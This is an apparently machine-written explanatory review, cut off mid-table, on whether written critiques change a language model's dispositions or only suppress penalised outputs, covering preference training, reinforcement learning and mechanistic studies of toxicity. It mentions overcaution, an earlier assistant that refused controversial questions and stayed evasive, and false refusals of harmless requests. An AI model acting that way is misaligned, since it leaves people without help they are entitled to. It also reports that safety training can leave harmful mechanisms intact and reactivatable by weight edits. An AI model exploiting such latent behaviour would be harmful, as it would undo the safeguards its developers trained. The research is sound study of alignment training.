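# Whether natural-language critique improves language model behaviour beyond suppressing penalised outputs

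## Rejection, correction and explanation as training signals

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of text, then train it further to answer requests usefully and decline to help with harmful ones. Much of this further training uses feedback. A person or another model judges an output, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The feedback can be a single number or a paragraph explaining what was wrong with the output and why. One hope is that training on explanations changes how a model tends to act, while training on scores only makes it give one kind of answer less often. Testing this requires some idea of how feedback affects a model and what would count as a change in how it tends to act.

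### Training after pretraining

*WildTrace* (2026) lists the three methods developers usually combine at this stage: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. All three treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs given an input, and work by shifting those probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, and uses no bad answers. It raises the probability of each answer given its prompt, word by word. The training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, began this way, with answers written by hired labellers (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

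In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and something scores them. For mathematics or code a program can often check the result. For most other requests developers train a grader, also called a reward model: labellers compare pairs of answers, and the grader learns to assign numbers so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people prefer. The policy then trains to maximise

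$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term penalises the policy $\pi$ for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's own. It applies the difference to every word of the answer alike. A long solution with one bad line therefore becomes less probable from beginning to end. And when every answer in the group scores zero the differences vanish and learning stalls, a problem that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, set out to fix.

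Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model can be trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate grader. Each update in direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The pairs record which answer people preferred, but not why.

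### The ladder of feedback

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. A trainer could respond to this answer in at least three ways.

Bare rejection, such as a score of zero or the sentence "that was incorrect", is the least informative signal because it doesn't identify what was wrong. The answer might have been rejected because the app doesn't exist (the researchers invented it), because the answer was too short or too casual, or because the model shouldn't have helped at all. Any change to the weights that makes this answer less probable satisfies the signal equally well, including changes that no trainer would want.

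A correction, such as a one-line refusal, supplies a better output without explaining what was wrong with the first. This considerably narrows what the model might learn, since it now has an output to imitate as well as one to avoid. But the model could still learn a rule such as "decline whenever the word *hack* appears".

In an explanatory critique, the trainer writes that the answer was harmful because breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. If the model learns to act on that reason, it should help someone who is locked out of their own router, even though the request looks similar to the original. It should also decline to help someone read a colleague's email, even though that request shares almost no words with the original. But a reason can appear in the training text without the model learning to act on it.

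These signals sometimes overlap in real training data. When Bai and colleagues had their model rewrite the wifi answer, the model told the user that hacking into the network would be an invasion of privacy and advised against it. That correction contains a rationale, the part of a response that gives reasons for what the response does. An experiment that compares "corrections" with "critiques" may therefore include reasons in both sets of training data, so it is worth reading the corrections before relying on the label.

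Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that the usual reward provides a single bit of information per attempt, whereas a written comment can locate an error or name the constraint that the answer violated. However, how much of the information in a comment affects the model's weights depends on the training procedure, and procedures differ a great deal.

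### Four routes from critique to weights

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), orders the training methods by how much of the critique's original wording they keep, from the full text down to a single number. Four methods are relevant here: a trainer can have the model revise its answer and imitate the revision, put the feedback in the model's prompt, train the model to predict the critique, or turn the critique into a score.

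Imitation learning from language feedback was an early method for training large language models on revisions of their own outputs. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) argues that a comparison between two outputs conveys little about what people want. In its method, the model receives a task, its own first attempt and a person's written feedback, and produces many refinements. A scoring function picks the refinement that best matches the feedback, and the researchers then fine-tune a model to produce that refinement from the task alone. With 100 pieces of feedback on summaries of Reddit posts, a fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take five points.

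The result did not hold in the same form at a larger scale. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 pieces of feedback from hired annotators. Evaluators now preferred the method's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on human-written summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on the model's own first attempts. The drop was partly because the new human summaries were much better than the old ones. But with 100 samples, the method also lost to the off-the-shelf model that had written the first attempts, which it had beaten in 2022. The researchers suspect that the difference in feedback was responsible, because they had written the original comments themselves and had often spelled out what a good summary should include.

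Results in the same paper temper the complaint about comparisons, which evidently carried plenty of usable information. When the researchers used a grader trained only on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries, the results beat those of every model fine-tuned without it, though this method needs much more computation at the time of use, so the contest isn't like-for-like. Combining the grader with language feedback did better still, reaching 50.8%, which suggests that the two signals carried partly different information. When the researchers asked the model to improve a summary without giving it any feedback, evaluators preferred the new version to the original 59.4% of the time; adding feedback raised this to 63.9%. All of these results concern skill at summarising, not conduct.

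The final training step uses a post and an improved summary. The critique shaped the summary but is not included, so the model is trained on a correction without an explanation, unless the revision happens to include the reasons for the changes.

Constitutional AI applied the same approach to conduct and had the model write the critiques. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They asked the model to criticise each answer using a written principle, picked at random from a set of 16, and then to rewrite the answer. They repeated this four times per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful. They also tried asking for the revision without a critique, which made little difference for large models. The second stage used reinforcement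 learning. The fine-tuned model produced two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. They trained a grader on these choices and used its scores for the reinforcement learning. Because Constitutional AI uses critiques in the first stage and scores in the second, its overall results are hard to credit to either.

**Conditioning on the feedback.** Instead of discarding the critique after the revision, one can keep it in the model's prompt during training. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the feedback in front of the instruction and trained the model to produce the answer that had attracted it. The model learns which answers go with which comments, good, bad and mixed. At the time of use one supplies the comment one would like to receive, such as praise for correct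 and compact code, and the model favours answers likely to earn it:

$$\pi(o \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, o).$$

Here $o$ is the answer, $x$ the instruction and $c^+$ the favourable comment. This approach keeps the whole critique, but the good behaviour depends on a phrase in the prompt, which is a drawback if the model needs to behave well without it.

Song and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. They gave a model feedback on its first attempt, let it try again, and rewarded both attempts. The second attempts improved but the first ones barely did, so the model had become better at using feedback but still depended on it. To address this, they used self-distillation, which trains a model to produce without feedback what it produces, or rates highly, when the feedback is in its prompt. In their version, the model learns to give its revised answer on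 the first attempt, so the method overlaps with the revision route.

Hübotter and colleagues do something more economical. They leave the original answer as it is and ask how probable each of its words would have been had the model already seen the feedback. For the word at position $t$ in answer $y$, with feedback $f$, the training signal is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

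The training signal for a word is negative where the feedback makes the word less probable, and close to zero where the feedback makes no difference. In one example, the model wrote a short function returning the numbers from 1 to *n* and received the comment "Don't include n". The signal was strongly negative at a few places and near zero elsewhere, whereas GRPO would have penalised the entire function. This is a reason to expect more from text than from a score, since text lets the procedure locate the fault. But the comment doesn't explain why *n* should be excluded, so the model may locate the fault without understanding it. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that existing self-distillation objectives don't guarantee steady improvement, and that judging word by word can miss the delayed consequences of an early decision.

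**Predicting the critique.** A third option is to train the model to write the critique. Song and colleagues add this as a secondary objective alongside the reward. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, make it central, and their design comes closest to the ladder above. A model first attempted tasks in airline customer service, retail customer service and a simulated web shop. An expert model with access to the answer key then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. The training input included the mistake, followed by a fixed message that the action was incorrect, with a request for an explanation and a better action. Some models learned to reply with the correction, some with the critique and some with both. After training, the models were used without being asked for critiques.

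Training on the critique alone beat training on the correction alone in all eight pairings of model and environment. This compares explanation with correction directly, although it measures skill at using tools. The experiment doesn't test rejection alone, since the fixed message, which is itself a bare rejection, appears in both conditions.

Many modern graders write an assessment before giving a verdict, but the model in training often doesn't benefit from that reasoning because it is reduced to a score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a design in which the grader writes an explanation and then names the better answer, and the reward is the log-probability of that final verdict. Luo and colleagues illustrate what is lost with two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. Both might be scored 0.8. In one variant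 of Constitutional AI, the judging model reasoned step by step about which answer was less harmful, but the researchers kept only the resulting preference, restricted to between 40 and 60 percent to prevent overconfidence.

A grader may give bad reasons for a correct verdict. Guessing between two answers will be right half the time, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *EnGRICH* that rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces any bad reasoning that came with them. They give the grader extra reward for covering the points a sound critique should make. This improves the grader's reasoning, but a model trained only on the verdicts still doesn't receive that reasoning.

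Training on scores alone discards the explanation of each particular case, but it does not necessarily lose the reasons entirely. If a grader applies the same principle to thousands of answers, its scores will reflect that principle, and a model could in theory learn the pattern from the scores. Whether that pattern is enough to recover the principle is an empirical question.

### Suppression, disposition and five ways to tell them apart

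Suppression lowers the probability of the penalised outputs without changing the model's behaviour more widely. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones absent from training. In either case, the model should stop recommending VeryEasyHack after training on the wifi example. Its behaviour elsewhere should differ between the two, and there are five places to look for the difference.

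The most direct test is a held-out one, which evaluates the model in situations that differ in kind from the training data. For example, a model working as an office assistant could be tested on whether it opens a colleague's private messages when doing so would finish a job sooner. Suppressing a penalised answer about wifi would not help there, so good conduct is evidence of something broader. It doesn't show that the feedback was responsible, because pretraining text already contains a great deal about privacy. Testing that requires a comparison with the same model trained on different feedback. Small changes to the prompt also matter. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT produced less toxic text than its predecessor GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but not otherwise. Testing only with the respectful prompt would have made the improvement look more general than it was.

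Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are the best available check on whether a model has learned the reason for refusing or only the wording of harmful requests. Someone locked out of their own router uses much the same words as a would-be intruder, and a model that turns them away because of that resemblance commits a false refusal. Feedback can easily encourage this error. Bai and colleagues report that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck in evasive replies for the rest of a conversation, because the crowdworkers rating it had rewarded evasiveness. A low false refusal rate is informative only alongside the rate at which the same model declines the harmful versions, since a model with no safety training would also rarely refuse harmless requests.

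Another test is adversarial pressure, or red teaming, in which people or programs try to elicit the bad behaviour. Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with its models, bait them into saying something harmful and rate their own success from 0 to 4. A successful attack shows that the model can still produce the behaviour. If every attack fails, the model may still be vulnerable to others, and a model that refused every request would also pass. Resistance may also reflect a superficial habit. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models, though less harmful, answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate that scored well, such as telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

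A fourth test is to retrain the model briefly on a few harmful or unrelated examples and see whether the old behaviour returns. If it returns much faster than a comparable model learns it from scratch, the original training probably left most of the underlying mechanisms in place. The comparison is essential because large models learn many things from few examples. Even then, the result is ambiguous, because a tendency that held in every ordinary situation might still give way when someone deliberately trains against it. The test also has trouble separating ability from inclination, since a model that has become unwilling to explain how to break into a network may still know how.

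Lastly, researchers can look for internal change by comparing the model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes, before and after training. A cruder method compares the model's outputs as a whole. Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2023 and were surprised to find that fine-tuning on revised summaries had moved the model further from its starting point than fine-tuning on human-written ones. But this distance doesn't show what kind of change occurred. A new habit of phrasing can shift a model's outputs a long way, while a small internal adjustment might alter its behaviour in many situations. If the internal pattern behind a penalised behaviour is still there after training, that is stronger evidence that the behaviour was only suppressed. It isn't conclusive, though, because a model must still represent burglary to recognise and refuse a request for help with one.

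## What a penalty without reasons does to a model's probabilities

A model's probabilities for its possible outputs must add up to one, so when a penalty without reasons makes one output less likely, others become more likely. Whether behaviour improves depends on which outputs those are. The calculation for a single token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step, can be done by hand.

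### Penalising one token

At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the model produces token $k$ and the trainer penalises it. Training moves the logits in the direction that lowers $\log p_k$ fastest. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, its slope is $1 - p_k$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other. A penalty steps against these slopes, so with step size $\eta$,

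$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq k.$$

The penalised token's logit falls in proportion to $1 - p_k$, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The formula does not depend on what the tokens mean or why the trainer objected.

In this example, a model has four possible continuations, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The step size is 1, which is larger than in normal training but makes the effect visible. Penalising the first continuation lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The last column shows the result of penalising the fourth instead.

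| Continuation | Before | After penalising the first | After penalising the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

When the trainer penalises the first continuation, that continuation's probability falls by 0.16 and the runner-up's rises by about 0.14. The runner-up held three quarters of the remaining probability before the update but receives almost nine tenths of what the penalty frees, so the update slightly strengthens the model's existing ranking of the alternatives. Suppose the first continuation recommends VeryEasyHack, the invented app from the wifi example. The penalty changes only the wording if the runner-up recommends the same app in different words, but it improves the behaviour if the runner-up is a refusal.

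Penalising the fourth continuation raises the probability of the first by 0.09, even though the fourth had a probability of only 0.02. Most of the increase comes from the second and third continuations, which were not penalised. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops their analysis, explains it through the softmax denominator. One way to make a token less probable is to increase the total that its score is divided by, and raising the largest logit increases that total fastest. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

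Tang, Zhan and colleagues saw both patterns when training models on mathematics in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). Heavier penalties on high-probability tokens in wrong answers spread the model's probabilities more evenly, as in the third column of the table, while heavier penalties on low-probability tokens made the probabilities more concentrated, as in the fourth.

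The squeezing effect matters most for methods that penalise answers the model would rarely write itself. In direct preference optimisation, the rejected answer often comes from a fixed dataset and becomes less likely during training, which makes the squeezing worse. The thesis reports that the preferred answers eventually lost probability too, while the model's most likely token at each position gained it, and that some models began repeating stock phrases. Training a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers beforehand reduced the problem by making the rejected ones more probable, though if those answers are harmful, this first teaches the model to give them. After four passes of preference training, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers above those of an ordinary one 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

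### Paraphrases, opposites and rare faults

There is good evidence that penalties can leave the content of an answer intact. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove information from a trained model by lowering the probability of answers that contain it. Before unlearning, a model said that the writer Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. A standard unlearning method cut the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English."

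The researchers also found this effect when they sampled many answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. The most probable group was also the closest in meaning to the answers they wanted to remove, and it gained probability when training began. A cruder method eventually suppressed the paraphrases, but only by damaging the model so badly that it answered a question by repeating "always". The researchers had more success when they penalised the model's own most confident alternatives along with the original answer. This remedy also uses no reasons and works by penalising more of the answers that share the fault.

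Reinforcement learning does something similar by default, because the model writes fresh answers as it trains. Once it starts producing the paraphrase, a competent grader can reject that as well. But Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the correction weakens as the fault becomes rarer, because the procedure directly penalises only the answers the model samples. In a small experiment, they trained a model to complete "This man is a" with two inoffensive tokens. Standard methods quickly reduced the total probability of completions containing swear words and similar terms, then made little further progress. A method that searched for bad completions and penalised them kept reducing that probability, though average reward was almost the same across the methods. A penalty without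 reasons can therefore leave a small probability of bad behaviour that barely affects the average score.

The freed probability can also go to an output worse than a paraphrase. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. The four-continuation example cannot produce this result because it lets each logit move independently. In a real model, tokens with related meanings have related internal vectors, and the update follows the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". The subtraction cancels most of what the two vectors share, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

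The same thing happened when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations in the model prevented the decline. The feedback in this experiment on conduct was a correction, because it included preferred answers as well as rejected ones. Even a correction can move a model away from the intended behaviour, depending on how the two answers differ.

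### Training only on wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a penalty alone is useless, as these failures might suggest, by training models on mathematics with the correct answers left out.

The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition-style problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct attempts, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The researchers compared both with standard algorithms that use all the attempts, including GRPO. They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all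 given many tries. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of test problems were as follows.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
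| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Penalising wrong attempts raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO did, although the training never rewarded a correct solution. The penalty did more than suppress wrong attempts, since the model became better at problems it had not trained on. But pass@256 on MATH didn't change. The model could already solve these problems occasionally, and the penalty made it solve them more often. The rise on AIME 2025 may reflect new ability, but it amounts to only two of the competition's 30 problems.

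The other model, Qwen3-4B, can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored before this training with the mode switched on. Training only on correct attempts brought no improvement. Penalties alone seem to have brought out a way of working that the model already had but wasn't using.

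Zhu and colleagues explain their results with nearly the same formula as the one above, except that theirs multiplies every change by the penalised token's own probability. This makes the updates smaller when that token is unlikely but does not change their direction. When the model is almost certain of a token, such as a bracket or a common word, the factor $1 - p_k$ is close to zero, so a penalty barely changes the token's probability and the model keeps its basic language ability. The probability taken from a penalised token goes to the alternatives the model already favours, which are often correct if the model was trained heavily on mathematics. Once the model stops making a mistake, the penalties for it stop. By contrast, rewarding correct attempts keeps raising the probability of the same solutions at the expense of other good ones, which would explain why pass@256 fell.

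Mathematics suits this mechanism because every answer is right or wrong, so any reduction in the total probability of wrong answers is an equal increase for right ones. With conduct, making harmful answers less likely doesn't necessarily make good ones more likely, because an answer that isn't harmful may still be evasive or refuse to help someone locked out of their own router.

Even in mathematics, the protection doesn't last indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of training steps on wrong attempts alone. When they added the correct attempts back at a tenth of the weight, they avoided the decline, and the model scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem, matching the best standard algorithm.

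### Where the model has little to fall back on

If penalties work by redirecting probability towards what a model has already learned, they should fail where it has learned little. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. They measured pass@k before training to judge how well each model's abilities matched each task. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They masked incorrect attempts to make the positive-only version and correct attempts to make the negative-only version.

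On mathematics, where Qwen was strong, penalties alone raised its score on a set of 500 problems from 40.8% to 68.7%, compared with 70.3% for rewards alone and 71.0% for both. On SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, Qwen started at 1.5% and stayed there with penalties alone, but reached 24.8% with rewards alone and 42.6% with both. Llama showed the same pattern on these puzzles, rising from 0.8% to 13.0% with rewards alone but falling to zero with penalties alone.

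Qwen may do well at mathematics partly because it has memorised problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for about a fifth of the 500 problems. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested tasks with newly defined operations, for which they found no such memorisation. Llama was already good at these, and penalties alone raised its score from 60.4% to 67.2%, close to the 69.2% it reached with rewards alone. The effect evidently does not require memorised test problems.

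However, the split between strong and weak domains is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers class Llama as weak at mathematics, but on the 500 problems, penalties alone raised its score from 32.5% to 36.9%, slightly above the 35.7% it reached with rewards alone. The contrast is clearest on puzzles that the models almost never solved.

Tang and colleagues found further limits when they started from three other models. Penalties alone improved a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, though less than training on both correct and incorrect attempts. They harmed a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. With Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without that preparation, the reward fluctuated and the output eventually turned into garbled characters. The researchers' explanation is that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens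 until irrelevant ones became common. When only correct attempts were rewarded, the same model began guessing answers instead of working them out. These experiments all concern skill. They suggest what penalties alone can do, but none includes a condition with written reasons, so they don't show whether explanations would help more.

### When every attempt fails

A model's existing knowledge also determines whether GRPO receives any signal. For a problem with $G$ attempts and scores $r_i$ of 0 or 1, the simplest version of GRPO weights each attempt by

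$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure has a weight of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero. Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores, but the weights are still zero when all the scores are the same.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is at least 83.2% when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that *DRIFT* (2026) treats as reliable. It falls to about 8% when $p$ is 1%.

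Uninformative groups are common in practice. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) recorded 800 groups of four attempts while a model trained on grade-school mathematics, and 69% of the groups produced no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the range of useful problems shrinks as a model improves, because more groups contain only correct attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence of harm than its size suggests, because a worse model would fail more often anyway.

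One fix is to give every failure a weight of −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proves that, on average, the extra updates from groups that failed completely increase the chance that at least one of the $G$ attempts succeeds. But the size of this average effect depends on how much probability the model already gives correct answers. If it gives them none, every possible answer receives the same penalty, and the penalties cancel out on average because the model can't lower every probability at once. Individual updates then only move probability from one wrong answer to another.

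This may account for part of the disagreement between the negative-only experiments. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong attempt a raw score of −1, so problems with no successes still contributed. Wu and colleagues changed only which attempts they masked and kept the other DAPO settings, so groups without a success presumably contributed nothing. On puzzles that Qwen solved 1.5% of the time, most groups would have had no successes. Penalties may have failed there partly because the model received so few of them, and partly because it had no good alternative to move towards.

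Other fixes change the problems or add information. DAPO, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes it, detects groups of attempts with identical scores and samples replacements, which saves computation but teaches the model nothing about the problems it can't solve. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening of a worked solution, adjusting the length until some attempts succeed and others fail. This makes many impossible problems usable, but only by supplying part of the solution. Written feedback also adds information, because comments on two failed attempts can differ even when the scores are the same.

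### One score for a whole answer

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO penalises the sound lines of a failed solution along with the faulty one, but comparing attempts recovers some information about which line is at fault. In the group with two successes and six failures, suppose all eight attempts begin with the same correct equation. The two successes push its probability up by 1.5 in total and the six failures push it down by 1.5, so it stays roughly the same. A mistake that occurs only in the failures is penalised without any offsetting reward, so with enough varied attempts the scores can locate the fault statistically. *TTPO* (2026) points out that training on failures alone removes this balance, so the correct equation takes the full penalty. It therefore penalises only the half of the tokens that look most anomalous, judged by their probability and the model's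 certainty at that point.

The balance is imperfect even in ordinary GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes cases in which correct answers gained little probability, or lost some, because wrong answers with similar steps were penalised. Reducing the penalties on those steps made the models better at mathematics. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) describes the corresponding error in correct answers, where a useless or mistaken step gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

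Scores alone can't distinguish between two features that always appear together. If every answer that a grader rejects is both harmful and casual in tone, and every answer it accepts is neither, the scores fit a rule against casual language just as well as a rule against harm. More samples of the same kind won't separate the two rules. A trainer could add casual answers that are harmless, or could write that the tone was fine and the advice was the problem. Writing that sentence takes less work, but it helps only if training can make the model act on it.

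### Effects on other prompts

The calculations so far describe one prompt at a time, but a disposition has to hold across many. A penalty on one prompt can change the answers to others because the same weights produce them all. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, how far an update spreads depends on how strongly it squeezed the distribution for the penalised prompt, how similarly the model processes the two prompts internally, and how probable the answer to the other prompt already was.

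Rejecting the VeryEasyHack answer without giving a reason could therefore make a model less willing to help someone read a colleague's email, but only if the model processes the two requests as similar because both involve an intrusion, despite their different wording. If it groups requests mainly by vocabulary, the penalty would instead make it less willing to help the person locked out of their own router. Which effect the same penalty has depends on the model's internal organisation, which comes mostly from earlier training.

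The theory therefore does not limit a bare penalty to suppression, and in the experiments on mathematics the penalty did considerably more. But a bare penalty only pushes the model away from the penalised output, without indicating what to produce instead. A trainer who wants a refusal but gets a paraphrase of that output can only penalise the paraphrase too and see what the model produces next.

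## What remains inside a model after its outputs are penalised

Training can make a penalised output less probable by removing the mechanism that produced it, or by leaving the mechanism in place but preventing it from running. The output probabilities may look identical in both cases. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by comparing the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) before and after training. The best-known work of this kind is on toxic language, a simple behaviour. The researchers trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the feedback showed which answer was preferred without giving reasons.

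### Toxicity in GPT-2 before and after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI with 24 layers. A list of 1,024 numbers, the residual stream, carries the model's state for each token from layer to layer. In every layer, 4,096 neurons read this state and add something to it. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its response:

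$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the current state, and $\sigma$ lets strong positive matches through while turning most negative ones into numbers just below zero.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's final-layer state, on about 560,000 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. They then selected the model's 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe. Projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary shows which words each one makes more likely. Several promoted swear words, while one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

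A vector can resemble the probe without affecting the output, so the researchers tested the effect directly. They ran GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text and subtracted one of the vectors from its final state as it wrote. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting the probe's own direction lowered it to 0.245.

The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). They paired two GPT-2 continuations of each Wikipedia sentence, an ordinary one as the preferred answer and a toxic one, produced by steering the model with their probe, as the rejected answer. They made 24,576 pairs, though training brought no further improvement after about 6,000. Toxicity on the difficult prompts fell to 0.208.

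The weights had barely changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 would mean the same direction). But the toxic neurons now responded less, because tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset, a fairly consistent shift in the residual stream away from the states that activated those neurons.

Most value vectors in the layers just before the toxic neurons had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. The researchers attribute this mismatch to inactive neurons, which in GPT-2 output small negative numbers instead of zero. Multiplying a vector's shift by a small negative number reverses its direction, and many of these small reversed shifts add up to the offset.

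If the toxic neurons were intact, it should be possible to reactivate them. Without retraining the model, the researchers multiplied by ten the key vectors of the seven neurons whose value vectors most resembled the probe. A neuron that still responded weakly to a prompt now responded at least ten times as strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and fluency didn't change.

This is good evidence that DPO left the means of producing toxic text in place. It's weaker evidence that the old behaviour returned exactly, because amplifying toxic neurons tenfold would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, and models with equal average scores can still produce different outputs. The edit also requires access to the weights.

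Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and widespread because DPO discourages large departures from the original model. If so, the neurons survived more because of that constraint than because the training pairs lacked reasons. Training on explanations under the same constraint would be just as likely to leave them intact.

### Toxic neurons account for little of DPO's effect

Lee also helped revise this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same pairs. They used activation patching to measure how much of the improvement came from quieting the toxic neurons. In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and left the other neurons as they were. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this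 should have removed most of the toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Original with four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
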